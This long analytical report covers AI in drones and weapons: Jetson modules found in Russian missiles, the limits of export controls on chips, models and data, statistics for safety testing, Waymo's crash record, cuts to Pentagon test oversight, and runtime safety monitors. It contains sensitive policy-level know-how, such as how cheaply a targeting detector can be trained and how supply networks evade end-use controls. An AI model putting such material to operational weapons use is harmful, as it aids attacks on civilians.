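The module in the missile dates from March 2025, according to Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*. Ukraine announced the find in August 2026, so the module went from the factory to the missile in 17 months at most. A first owner could have used and resold it in that time, but a quick diversion of new stock seems at least as likely.

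If Nvidia and its distributors keep good records, they can use a module's serial number to find the first buyer, and investigators can ask that buyer where the module went. The search may lead to a company that a court can punish, but more often it probably ends at a cash sale or a company that no longer exists. Each missile contains many parts to trace. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists identified 35 electronic components in the Monokhrom.

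Tracing works best on compliant companies, which keep records that can be searched and have a legitimate business to protect. A distributor that learns its modules ended up in a missile can stop supplying that customer. But this happens after the missile has been launched, and a network that uses each company only once has already switched to another.

### The drone rule of August 2026

The bureau also controls exports of complete drones, and in 2026 it relaxed those controls for civilian drones. The new rule took effect on 13 August, coincidentally one day after Ukraine announced that the S-71M contained a Jetson.

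Until 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied national security controls to drones that could fly for at least 30 minutes and cope with strong gusts. An interim rule in January eased licensing for drones with less than an hour of endurance. According to the bureau, the final rule drops the wind test and raises the endurance threshold to three hours, with matching changes for software and technology. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) reports that drones below that threshold remain subject only to anti-terrorism controls. They can therefore be exported to most countries without a licence.

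According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the bureau concluded that the old controls were ineffective and put American companies at a disadvantage. Its reasons were that most commercial drones can now fly for more than 30 minutes, and that universities and open-source communities around the world teach people to build drones that fly for over an hour.

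Sellers still need a licence for military users and uses in China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and some other countries. Drones specially designed for military use remain under a separate, stricter entry. DLA Piper advises exporters not to assume that the change removes all controls.

Endurance was never a good way to separate dangerous drones from harmless ones. The Molniya has a range of up to 40 km, which it would cover in 48 minutes even at 50 km/h, and a camera drone for surveying farmland may stay up longer. Replacing a technical limit with checks on the buyer therefore loses little in principle, but in practice it relies more on the end-use controls that 300 intermediaries have already evaded. The bureau's argument about drones also applies to edge chips, which are at least as easy to buy abroad.

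### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy, lowering the TPP threshold until it covers the modules in Russian weapons, would also cover many everyday computers and phones. The bureau would have to set the threshold at about 160, a thirtieth of the present level, to cover the original Orin Nano. Microsoft requires 40 trillion operations a second for its Copilot+ laptops, a TPP of 320 at 8 bits, so exporters would need licences for ordinary office computers. To cover the RK3568, the threshold would have to fall to 8, which almost every recent smartphone exceeds.

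Puri estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and for five ordinary jobs, including object recognition in self-driving cars. Every ordinary job needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop all five ordinary jobs.

Puri didn't study weapons, where the overlap is even closer. An attack drone can run the same detector on the same chip as a car, so no performance figure can distinguish the two.

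The bureau could make a smaller change by removing the exemption for chips outside data centres. Exporting Thor to some destinations would then require a licence, but the AGX Orin, at about 1,100, would still fall below every threshold in the entry. The change would not affect the modules from the Russian wreckage.

Restricting the machines that make chips might once have worked better. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, an early review of the options, judged that controls on chipmaking equipment were likely to be highly effective. Such controls still make sense for the most advanced processes, but they are too late for mature nodes, because Chinese factories already have the machines and Chinese designers such as Rockchip sell the finished processors.

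### Controls on models and training data

If the chips are too common to control, governments could try to control what runs on them. SIPRI has examined how far existing law already does this, which depends on two tests. Software needs a licence if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use an item on a control list. Technical information, which could include training data or a finished model, needs one if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance level. Anything already in the public domain is generally exempt from both tests.

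A free detector such as YOLOv5 fails both tests, because it has thousands of uses and anyone can download it. The result could be different if a company retrained the detector on thermal pictures of tanks so that a particular attack drone could recognise them. SIPRI notes that this kind of preparation reveals intent. Someone has to choose the pictures, label the objects and decide which mistakes matter. Many arms manufacturers also collect or commission their own data, which makes it easier to show that a model was meant for a weapon.

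Enforcement is much harder than classification. A small detection model stored at 8 bits takes up about three megabytes, less than many photographs. It can leave the country without a customs officer seeing it, so authorities have to rely on special audits and digital forensics, according to SIPRI. Some researchers and companies may not realise they are exporters.

SIPRI suggests that governments could state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could also add specific technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk countries and buyers. These steps would help a compliant company work out whether it needs a licence, but they would do little to stop Russian engineers from downloading a free model and retraining it in Russia, because the only export is a file that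 is already public.

In a February 2026 study, RAND also recommended focusing export controls on specialised military training data instead of hardware that is available everywhere, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026). RAND warned that overly strict controls could weaken American industry and push other countries towards Chinese products, because the US no longer has a monopoly on the technology. It also wants the bureau to have more money and more technical experts.

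Data is a better target for export controls than chips in one respect, because good battlefield images are scarce. A start-up in a country at peace can't easily film camouflaged artillery in the snow, and a rule against sharing such footage could slow the company down. An army at war has a camera on every drone and records new examples each day. The control would have the least effect on Russia and the most on armed groups and states that haven't fought recently. Officials would also have to decide which images count as military, since aerial pictures of trucks are useful for counting traffic as well as for attacking a convoy.

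### The case for compute controls

Some supporters of compute controls accept that the controls will miss small chips but still think they are worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose tracking powerful AI chips and building verification hardware into them. They expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of major risks to international security. This is a reasonable defence of controls on data-centre chips, but those controls don't reduce the risk from drones.

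A stronger argument for export controls is based on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. If controls keep a country from training a strong teacher, its small models should be weaker too. This probably matters for vision-language and robot-control models, which depend heavily on large-scale training. But the argument holds only while the country has no other teacher to copy. DeepSeek has published R1 and Meta has published its largest DINOv3 model, and export controls on chips can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

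An image detector doesn't need a large teacher at all, and training one from nothing takes surprisingly little computing power. Each training image costs about three times as much as an ordinary run of the model, because the software also has to work out how to adjust every parameter:

*training operations ≈ 3 × operations per image × number of images × passes through the data*

A small detector that needs 10 billion operations per image would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations to train for 500 passes through the roughly 120,000 training pictures in COCO. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over five million times as many.

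Nvidia's V100, a data-centre processor from 2017, can do 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a fifth of that speed, it would finish the job in about 20 hours, or perhaps a few days if loading the pictures slows it down. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, so no row of the entry covers it. Puri found that a cluster of ten cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. Most drone workshops don't even need to do this step, because they can adapt a free detector.

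Another argument is that whoever has the most computing power will keep an advantage in defence. Puri takes this seriously for spam and cyberattacks, where a defender can run large models to detect what small ones produce, but doubts that it holds for every threat. It partly holds for drones. A defender with a data centre could generate millions of training images for its interceptors or search quickly for decoys that fool the enemy's detector. But it would still need an interceptor in the right place for each drone, which a bigger data centre doesn't provide.

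Puri also concedes that some threats, including drone swarms, get worse with scale, and he expects limits on computing power to help there. This seems doubtful for current swarms, because their computing power is spread over many small boards and the rule scores each chip separately. If a thousand drones each carry an Orin Nano, none of those chips needs a licence on performance grounds. Limits on data-centre chips would matter more if a swarm relied on a large model to plan its attack.

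Export controls may still be useful even if they only delay the spread of a capability. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models an actor as acquiring a capability when its value to that actor exceeds its cost. The cost of reproducing what a leading laboratory has already done tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worthwhile, and the authorities have more of them to watch, so a control can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Export controls raise the cost, which delays the actors who were close to acquiring the capability.

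A simple version of the model shows how long the delay might be. If the cost halves at regular intervals, then:

*time gained = halving time × log₂(factor by which the control raises the cost)*

If the cost halves every year, a control that doubles it gains one year, and a control that raises it tenfold gains about three years and four months. If the cost instead halves every three and a half months, the rate at which Puri saw language models shrink, the tenfold increase gains less than a year.

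Sytsma's framework is deliberately simplified and doesn't predict dates for any real technology, but it helps show where delay is still possible. Almost no delay is possible for small detectors, because the model is free and the training costs less than the drone. Controls on large-scale training may still delay robot-control models that follow spoken instructions, at least until someone publishes a good enough model.

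Sytsma recommends using that time to control the things that turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common. For an attack drone, the obvious candidate is the explosive. An armed group may struggle to get military explosives in quantity, so policing their supply could limit what the group does with a free detector. Such controls would probably do little to limit Russia, which makes its own explosives.

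## How much testing shows that a device is safe enough

Suppose a company wants to sell a delivery drone that lowers parcels on a line into gardens. Before each drop, a detector on the drone checks the ground for people, and the drone waits if the detector finds anyone. The company has a trained model with a good COCO score. The company now needs to know how often the finished drone will miss a person.

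### From operating domain to field trials

The company first states the operating domain, the conditions in which the drone should work. It might choose daylight, wind below 30 km/h, no snow and a drop height of 15 metres. Test results apply only within these limits, so the drone has to detect when it leaves them. It can measure wind and light, but if it can't detect snow, it will fly over snow with a model that nobody has tested on snow. Even a narrow domain contains many situations. Six conditions with four levels each (four kinds of light, four kinds of ground and so on) make 4,096 combinations.

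Engineers then list the hazards by going through a delivery step by step and asking what could go wrong. The detector may miss a child lying on a trampoline, somebody may run under the drone after the check, or a hot chip may skip frames. The list will leave out any hazard that nobody thought of. Each listed hazard needs a target for how often it may happen. If someone is below in one drop out of 50, and the detector misses one person in 1,000, the drone will lower a parcel onto someone once in 50,000 drops. For a company making 10,000 drops a day, that is once every five days on average.

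The next step is to test the installed model on the real chip, because compression can change individual decisions. Engineers feed recorded pictures into the finished board and compare its detections with boxes people have drawn. They group the results by condition, because a good average can hide many misses of people in dark clothes on dark grass. They record the longest time the board takes to process a frame as well as the average, and repeat the test after the board has spent an hour in a heated chamber. These tests measure how often the model misses people in those pictures, but they show little about what the drone would do next, because a recorded picture doesn't change when the drone turns.

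A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the drone's real board to a simulated world. A simulator calculates where the drone is, draws what its camera would see and sends the picture to the board. The board runs the detector, tracker and controller as usual, but sends its motor commands to the simulator, which moves the virtual drone and draws the next picture. This happens 30 times a second. Engineers can make a virtual child run under the drone, disconnect a sensor or drop every third frame without endangering anyone. One test bench can run 1,440 one-minute scenarios a day. A simulation that runs entirely on office computers can cover far more, but it won't reveal whether the drone's chip is too slow.

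The weak point of a simulator is its rendered images, because a detector may detect simulated people more or less reliably than real ones. Engineers can check this by re-creating some real flights in the simulator and comparing the detections. Checking whether the simulated people behave realistically is harder.

Field trials come last. The company might start with dummies on a closed site, continue with a safety pilot watching each flight, and then open the service in one small town. Flights over real gardens can reveal hazards that nobody listed, such as washing lines and reflective ponds. A safety pilot makes the results harder to interpret, because when the pilot steps in, engineers have to work out what the drone would have done alone. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), describes developers of driverless cars doing the same after a test driver takes over. The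 bigger problem is that serious failures are rare, so a trial has to be very long to provide much evidence about them.

### The number of failure-free trials

Suppose the company wants to show that its drone misses fewer than one person in 1,000. A trial here is a drop with a person below, and *p* is the chance that the drone misses that person. If the trials are independent, then:

*chance of passing n trials in a row = (1 − p)ⁿ*

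A drone with *p* at exactly 1 in 1,000 is just bad enough to reject, so it should have little chance of passing. For a confidence level *C* of 95%, that chance should be 5%, or 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives:

*n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ p*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the company needs 3 ÷ *p* trials, or about 3,000, without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs about 4,700.

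The 95% means that a drone that misses one person in 1,000 would miss at least one person in 95 out of 100 such tests. It doesn't mean that the drone is 95% likely to be safe. A dishonest maker could repeat the whole test and report only a pass. Over ten tests, a drone this bad has a 40% chance of passing at least once, so an inspector needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

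Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| Limit to demonstrate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
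| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 miss in 1,000 trials | 690 trials | 3,000 trials | 4,600 trials |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 0.9 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 6 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 64 million miles | 275 million miles | 422 million miles |

The table includes a 50% column because, according to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes accepts that level for components. At that level, a component with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

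Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To know the rate to within 20%, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove by test driving alone, before release, that their cars cause few enough deaths. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles could be enough for them.

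### Correlated trials and changed conditions

The formula assumes that each trial gives new information. Suppose the company makes its 3,000 drops in only 30 gardens, 100 in each. If the drone can see a person on one lawn, it can probably see the same person there again. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth:

*effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of drops in each garden and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 drops count as about 275 independent ones, which support a limit of roughly one miss in 90 instead of one in 1,000. If the result depends entirely on the garden, they count as only 30. The company can't measure the correlation of its misses from a test with no misses, so it has to assume a value. It is safer to use 3,000 different gardens, or at least to vary the people,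 the light and the season.

The miss rate also depends on the mix of conditions. If the detector works perfectly by day but misses one person in 100 at dusk, and 1% of the test drops take place at dusk, the drone misses one person in 10,000 overall. If customers then order 20% of their parcels at dusk, it misses one in 500, even though the drone hasn't changed and every drop is still inside the operating domain. The company can correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each condition and weighting the rates by expected use, but then it needs enough trials in every condition.

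### What carries over after an update

Strictly speaking, the count of trials goes back to zero after every update, because *p* belongs to one version of the drone. Starting again each time would be hopeless for a product that changes monthly. But the company can relate the new version to the old one:

*chance the new version fails ≤ chance the old version fails + chance the two disagree*

The company measures disagreement by running both versions on recorded scenes and comparing their outputs. Nobody has to label the scenes, so the company can use every flight it has recorded. Suppose the old version passed its 3,000 trials and the two versions agree on 3,000 independent scenes. The company can then claim, with at least 90% confidence, that the new version misses fewer than two people in 1,000. The comparison works for a decision such as "wait or drop", but less well for steering, because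 a drone that turns differently sees different pictures from then on.

Other evidence is easier to reuse. The hazard list, the recorded scenes and the simulator remain useful, and a new detector doesn't invalidate an earlier test of the motors. The company still has to rerun the tests that involve the detector, including tests of its timing on the chip.

Evidence from before the trials also affects how much the trials prove. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that nobody starts testing a car knowing nothing about it. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a drone has no serious fault, and think that a faulty one would fail once in 1,000 trials. After 1,000 trials without failure, the probability they give to a serious fault falls from 10% to about 4%. Engineers who were only 50% sure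 at the start would still put it at about 27%. The researcher adds that later work extends this reasoning to changes in a car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove. Overconfident engineers would also need fewer trials under this method, so somebody outside the company should check the basis for their initial estimate.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the clearest case of a maker with enough data to draw conclusions about injuries. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 180 crashes instead of roughly 1,020.

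Waymo calculates its injury crash rate from the crash reports that US law requires from operators of driverless cars. It counts every crash in which anyone allegedly got hurt, whoever was at fault, and divides by its driverless miles. It calculates the rate for human drivers from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It raises the human rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also adjusts that rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

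Units can also distort such a comparison. A typical police-reported crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles, then comparing that rate with one company's crashes per mile, makes the company's fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

The adjustment for unreported crashes comes from national estimates and may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Crashes in which an airbag inflated, which Waymo doesn't adjust for reporting, are also down by 82%. The estimate has been stable, too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Waymo researchers that found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles.

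The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

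| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The two columns measure different kinds of crash over different periods, and IIHS had few miles from Austin, but the gap in San Francisco is still striking. It fits the warning in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that such comparisons depend on geography, operating domain and how researchers build the human benchmark. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would shrink the reduction from 90% to 66%. The reduction in injury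 crashes also varies by type of crash, and is 96% at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which it had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving newer cars, which have better safety features.

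A different objection, in Zipper's Bloomberg article *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), is that driverless cars make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often each kind of dangerous mistake happens. This is mostly convincing, because the injury count includes people hurt by both strange and ordinary mistakes. But the count can't include a mistake the whole fleet would make in conditions it hasn't yet encountered. For example, Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its record is a poor guide to how its cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

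Deaths are still too rare for a firm answer. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires that nobody dies. At the national rate, about three people would die over that distance. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about three instead of 58. It also re-created fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about rare events, but Waymo built the simulation itself. When the company was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average driver (*Perspective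 on Waymo's Safety Progress*). The fleet has since grown so much that it has covered most of that distance in a few years.

Software updates also make this record harder to interpret. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each. The 82% is therefore an average across many versions, weighted toward recent ones, and a faulty new release would barely change it at first. The figure also doesn't apply to other companies' cars. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for those cars because the companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Regulators could fix that by requiring companies to report miles along with crashes.

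### A drone that changes every few weeks

A small drone workshop is in a much weaker position. Suppose it revises its attack drone every three weeks and makes 50 test flights with each version. If all 50 succeed, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 6% of flights will fail. Fifty flights are enough to distinguish a drone that reaches its target 75% of the time from one that reaches it 15% of the time, but not to rule out a targeting mistake that happens once in 1,000 flights. To rule that out with the same confidence, the workshop would need about 3,000 successful flights, or about 143 a day until the next version.

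Ukraine has chosen to test and approve uncrewed systems quickly. Steckler writes that this took an average of one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This approach makes sense for a cheap drone with a pilot, because a failure usually means losing the drone and the pilot sees what went wrong. It makes much less sense for a self-targeting drone, because if the drone has no radio link and hits a bus, its operators may never find out and so won't know to stop using it.

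A careful workshop can still do a lot of testing in three weeks, since a single hardware-in-the-loop bench can run 3,000 one-minute scenarios in about two days. The workshop could also keep the targeting model unchanged while it revises the airframe and radio, so most of the evidence about target choice still applies. Nobody can make a hostile maker take either step, and its trials may themselves endanger the public, as Russia's did in Zaporizhzhia.

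### Military testing in the United States

American law requires the armed forces to test weapons under realistic combat conditions. This takes time and money. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation take up 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. The Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, and accidents still grounded the fleet for months in 2020. Testing too little can also leave weapons unready for combat. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, and they performed poorly in Ukraine because their initial tests hadn't prepared them for such heavy jamming.

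The Pentagon has since cut the office that oversees this work. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether the armed services' tests are good enough and reports to Congress, though it doesn't run most tests itself. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilian posts. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), describes the functions to be removed as redundant or not required by law. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

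GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the office before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The January total is about half of GAO's starting figure and just over a third of Breaking Defense's. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

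Staff told GAO that they each now had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the fields where the office lost expertise. That field includes jamming, which was the weakness in the Switchblade tests.

New drones may also avoid the testing office altogether. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route for prototypes and urgent needs, with roughly 110 programmes. The testing office was overseeing 15 of them in February 2026, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. Staff worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. Two Democratic critics of the cuts wrote the letter, but these figures come from GAO.

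Outsiders can check less than before because the office has removed all its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also short of staff, and had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

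Small drones probably don't need the years of testing that a fighter jet gets, as Steckler says. But a self-targeting drone needs more evidence than a piloted one of the same price, because no pilot can correct it. If the amount of testing depends on a weapon's price, both drones will get the same amount.

### How a safety case puts the evidence together

No single test covers every hazard, so a developer needs to combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery drone, the main claim might be that it injures fewer than one person per ten million drops within its operating domain. This claim depends on smaller ones: the drone recognises when it has left the domain, the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, and the line releases if it snags. The developer needs to give evidence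 for each, such as the 3,000 trials or the heat test, and state its assumptions.

Writing the safety argument down exposes gaps in it. A drone that lowers a parcel onto someone once in 50,000 drops does so 200 times in ten million. The main claim, that fewer than one drop in ten million causes an injury, then holds only if fewer than one in 200 of those contacts injures someone. The company has to show that the parcel comes down slowly enough, or add a second sensor and prove that it doesn't miss the same people as the first.

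Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its system is ready for the road. It groups the hazards, sets criteria for each group, and checks the claims and evidence before deployment. It later uses the crash figures to check whether this process works. Waymo also assesses every new release before use, which partly makes up for the crash data combining results from different releases.

A machine-learning component is harder to argue about than a brake, because nobody can read its behaviour from its design. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for this, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

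1. Scope: the developer states what the component does, where it works and which safety requirements it has to meet. Here, the detector must find people below the drone.
2. Requirements: the developer turns this into something measurable, such as fewer than one miss in 1,000 for people at least 40 pixels long, in every permitted light level.
3. Data: the developer shows that the pictures cover the operating domain and have accurate labels, and keeps a separate set for the final check.
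4. Training: the developer explains the choice of model and records how it performed during development.
5. Verification: testers run the model on the separate pictures, which the training team hasn't used, and check each requirement.
6. Deployment: engineers put the model into the drone and test the whole system, including what happens when the model is wrong.

A model may be quantised and compiled after training, so the developer should run the verification tests on the version installed on the device. AMLAS leaves the pass mark to the developer and whoever reviews the safety case, so a company could follow all six stages and still set the target too low or test on pictures that are too easy.

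The company writes its own safety case and wants to show that the device is safe enough, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. A good reviewer looks for flaws in the argument, for example by asking how many different gardens the 3,000 drops took place in. When the company changes the detector, the reviewer can also trace which claims depend on it and ask the company to repeat the tests that support them.

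## Safety monitors that override the model while it runs

A developer can also make the safety case depend less on the model by adding a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked component that watches the machine and switches to a safe action when the machine is about to cross a limit. The monitor limits the harm from the model's mistakes, though it doesn't make them rarer. Suppose a drone's model proposes a dangerous move once in 1,000 flights, and the monitor fails to stop one such move in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous move gets through once in a million flights. Demonstrating that rate by flying the whole drone would take about three million flights without a failure. Checking the model and the monitor separately takes about 3,000 trials each, and engineers can create dangerous moves on purpose to test the monitor.

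### The simplex design

Engineers call the usual layout simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts: a high-performance controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and traces its later use in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the machine's job. On a delivery drone, for example, it only has to brake and hover.

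Suppose a model uses camera images to steer such a drone at 15 m/s. A laser rangefinder, which the model doesn't use, measures the distance to whatever is ahead. The drone brakes at 5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass before braking starts.

*stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

Adding 3 metres and 22.5 metres gives 25.5 metres. The designer adds a margin and sets the monitor to act at 30 metres when the drone flies at this speed.

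The monitor repeats the same cycle 50 times a second. It first checks that the new rangefinder reading is plausible. The drone covers 0.3 metres per cycle, so a reading of 40 metres is plausible after one of 40.3, but a jump to 200 suggests a fault. The model then proposes a command, here to keep flying at 15 m/s. Because 40 metres is above the 30-metre threshold, the monitor passes the command to the motors.

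Two-thirds of a second later, the drone is 30 metres from a pale wall. The model has mistaken the wall for sky and still outputs a command to fly on. The monitor discards the command and switches to the safe controller, which brings the drone to a hover about 4.5 metres from the wall. Once the model outputs a command that leads away from the wall, the monitor can return control to the model.

Each check takes about ten arithmetic operations, so the monitor performs about 500 a second, compared with about 300 billion for a small detector. It can therefore run on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. If the microcontroller runs nothing else, every cycle takes almost the same time, and engineers can work out the maximum. Finding that maximum is much harder for a processor running a large model. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model can meet its deadline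 99% of the time and still offer no guarantee for the next cycle. The monitor should therefore also switch to the safe controller if no new command arrives in time.

The monitor can be certified because it is simple. A reviewer can read the whole program and prove that the drone stops in time at every combination of distance and speed, provided the brakes and rangefinder work as assumed. Nobody can do the same for a detector, because it has millions of parameters, there are far more possible input images than anyone could check, and there is no mathematical definition of what a person looks like to test it against.

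### The aviation standard

ASTM International, an organisation that publishes technical standards, has written this design into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269. In ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the untrusted part is the "complex function", which can be any hardware or software that hasn't gone through the usual aviation design checks. A machine-learning autopilot is one of the worked examples. Four other parts surround it:

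- An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with its limits.
- A switch connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state.

These four parts must meet the level of assurance required by the aircraft's safety assessment, but the complex function doesn't have to. A maker can therefore use an ordinary car component for that function, or an industrial one whose source code it can't get. By the same logic, it could use a Jetson module running a free detector.

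ASTM also separates the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the delivery drone, the limit is the wall and the threshold is 30 metres from it. The monitor protects only against situations that it can recognise and that a recovery function can still resolve. If the drone is already ten metres from the wall and flying towards it at 15 m/s, the monitor will detect the danger but no command can prevent the crash.

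The 2021 revision lets makers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Trials of an old model don't count for a new one, but the proof about stopping distance remains valid because it doesn't depend on which model is steering. The company would still have to retest how often the new model fails to detect people under a parcel, because the proof doesn't cover that.

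The standard describes a method but doesn't grant approval. When ASTM wrote it, aviation authorities had no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, though they did take an interest. Engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing helped write *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind the revision. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

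### A trial on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a monitor on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out autonomy software. In five flights in September 2024, the monitor supervised a human pilot who had been told to break its limits.

The monitor, called Guardrails, blends two commands instead of switching abruptly between them:

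*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command*

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1. The software calculates λ by simulating the recovery manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current position and speed, and finding the smallest margin along that path. The pilot therefore loses control gradually, and only while a turn can still save the aircraft.

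Guardrails passed all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot pulled back hard on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g. For this limit the software only capped the command, and the aircraft went over by a fraction of a g because its controls took time to respond. ASTM's definitions count crossing a limit that the aircraft must never cross as a failure, so a designer who needed a firm 4 g limit would have to cap the command somewhat lower.

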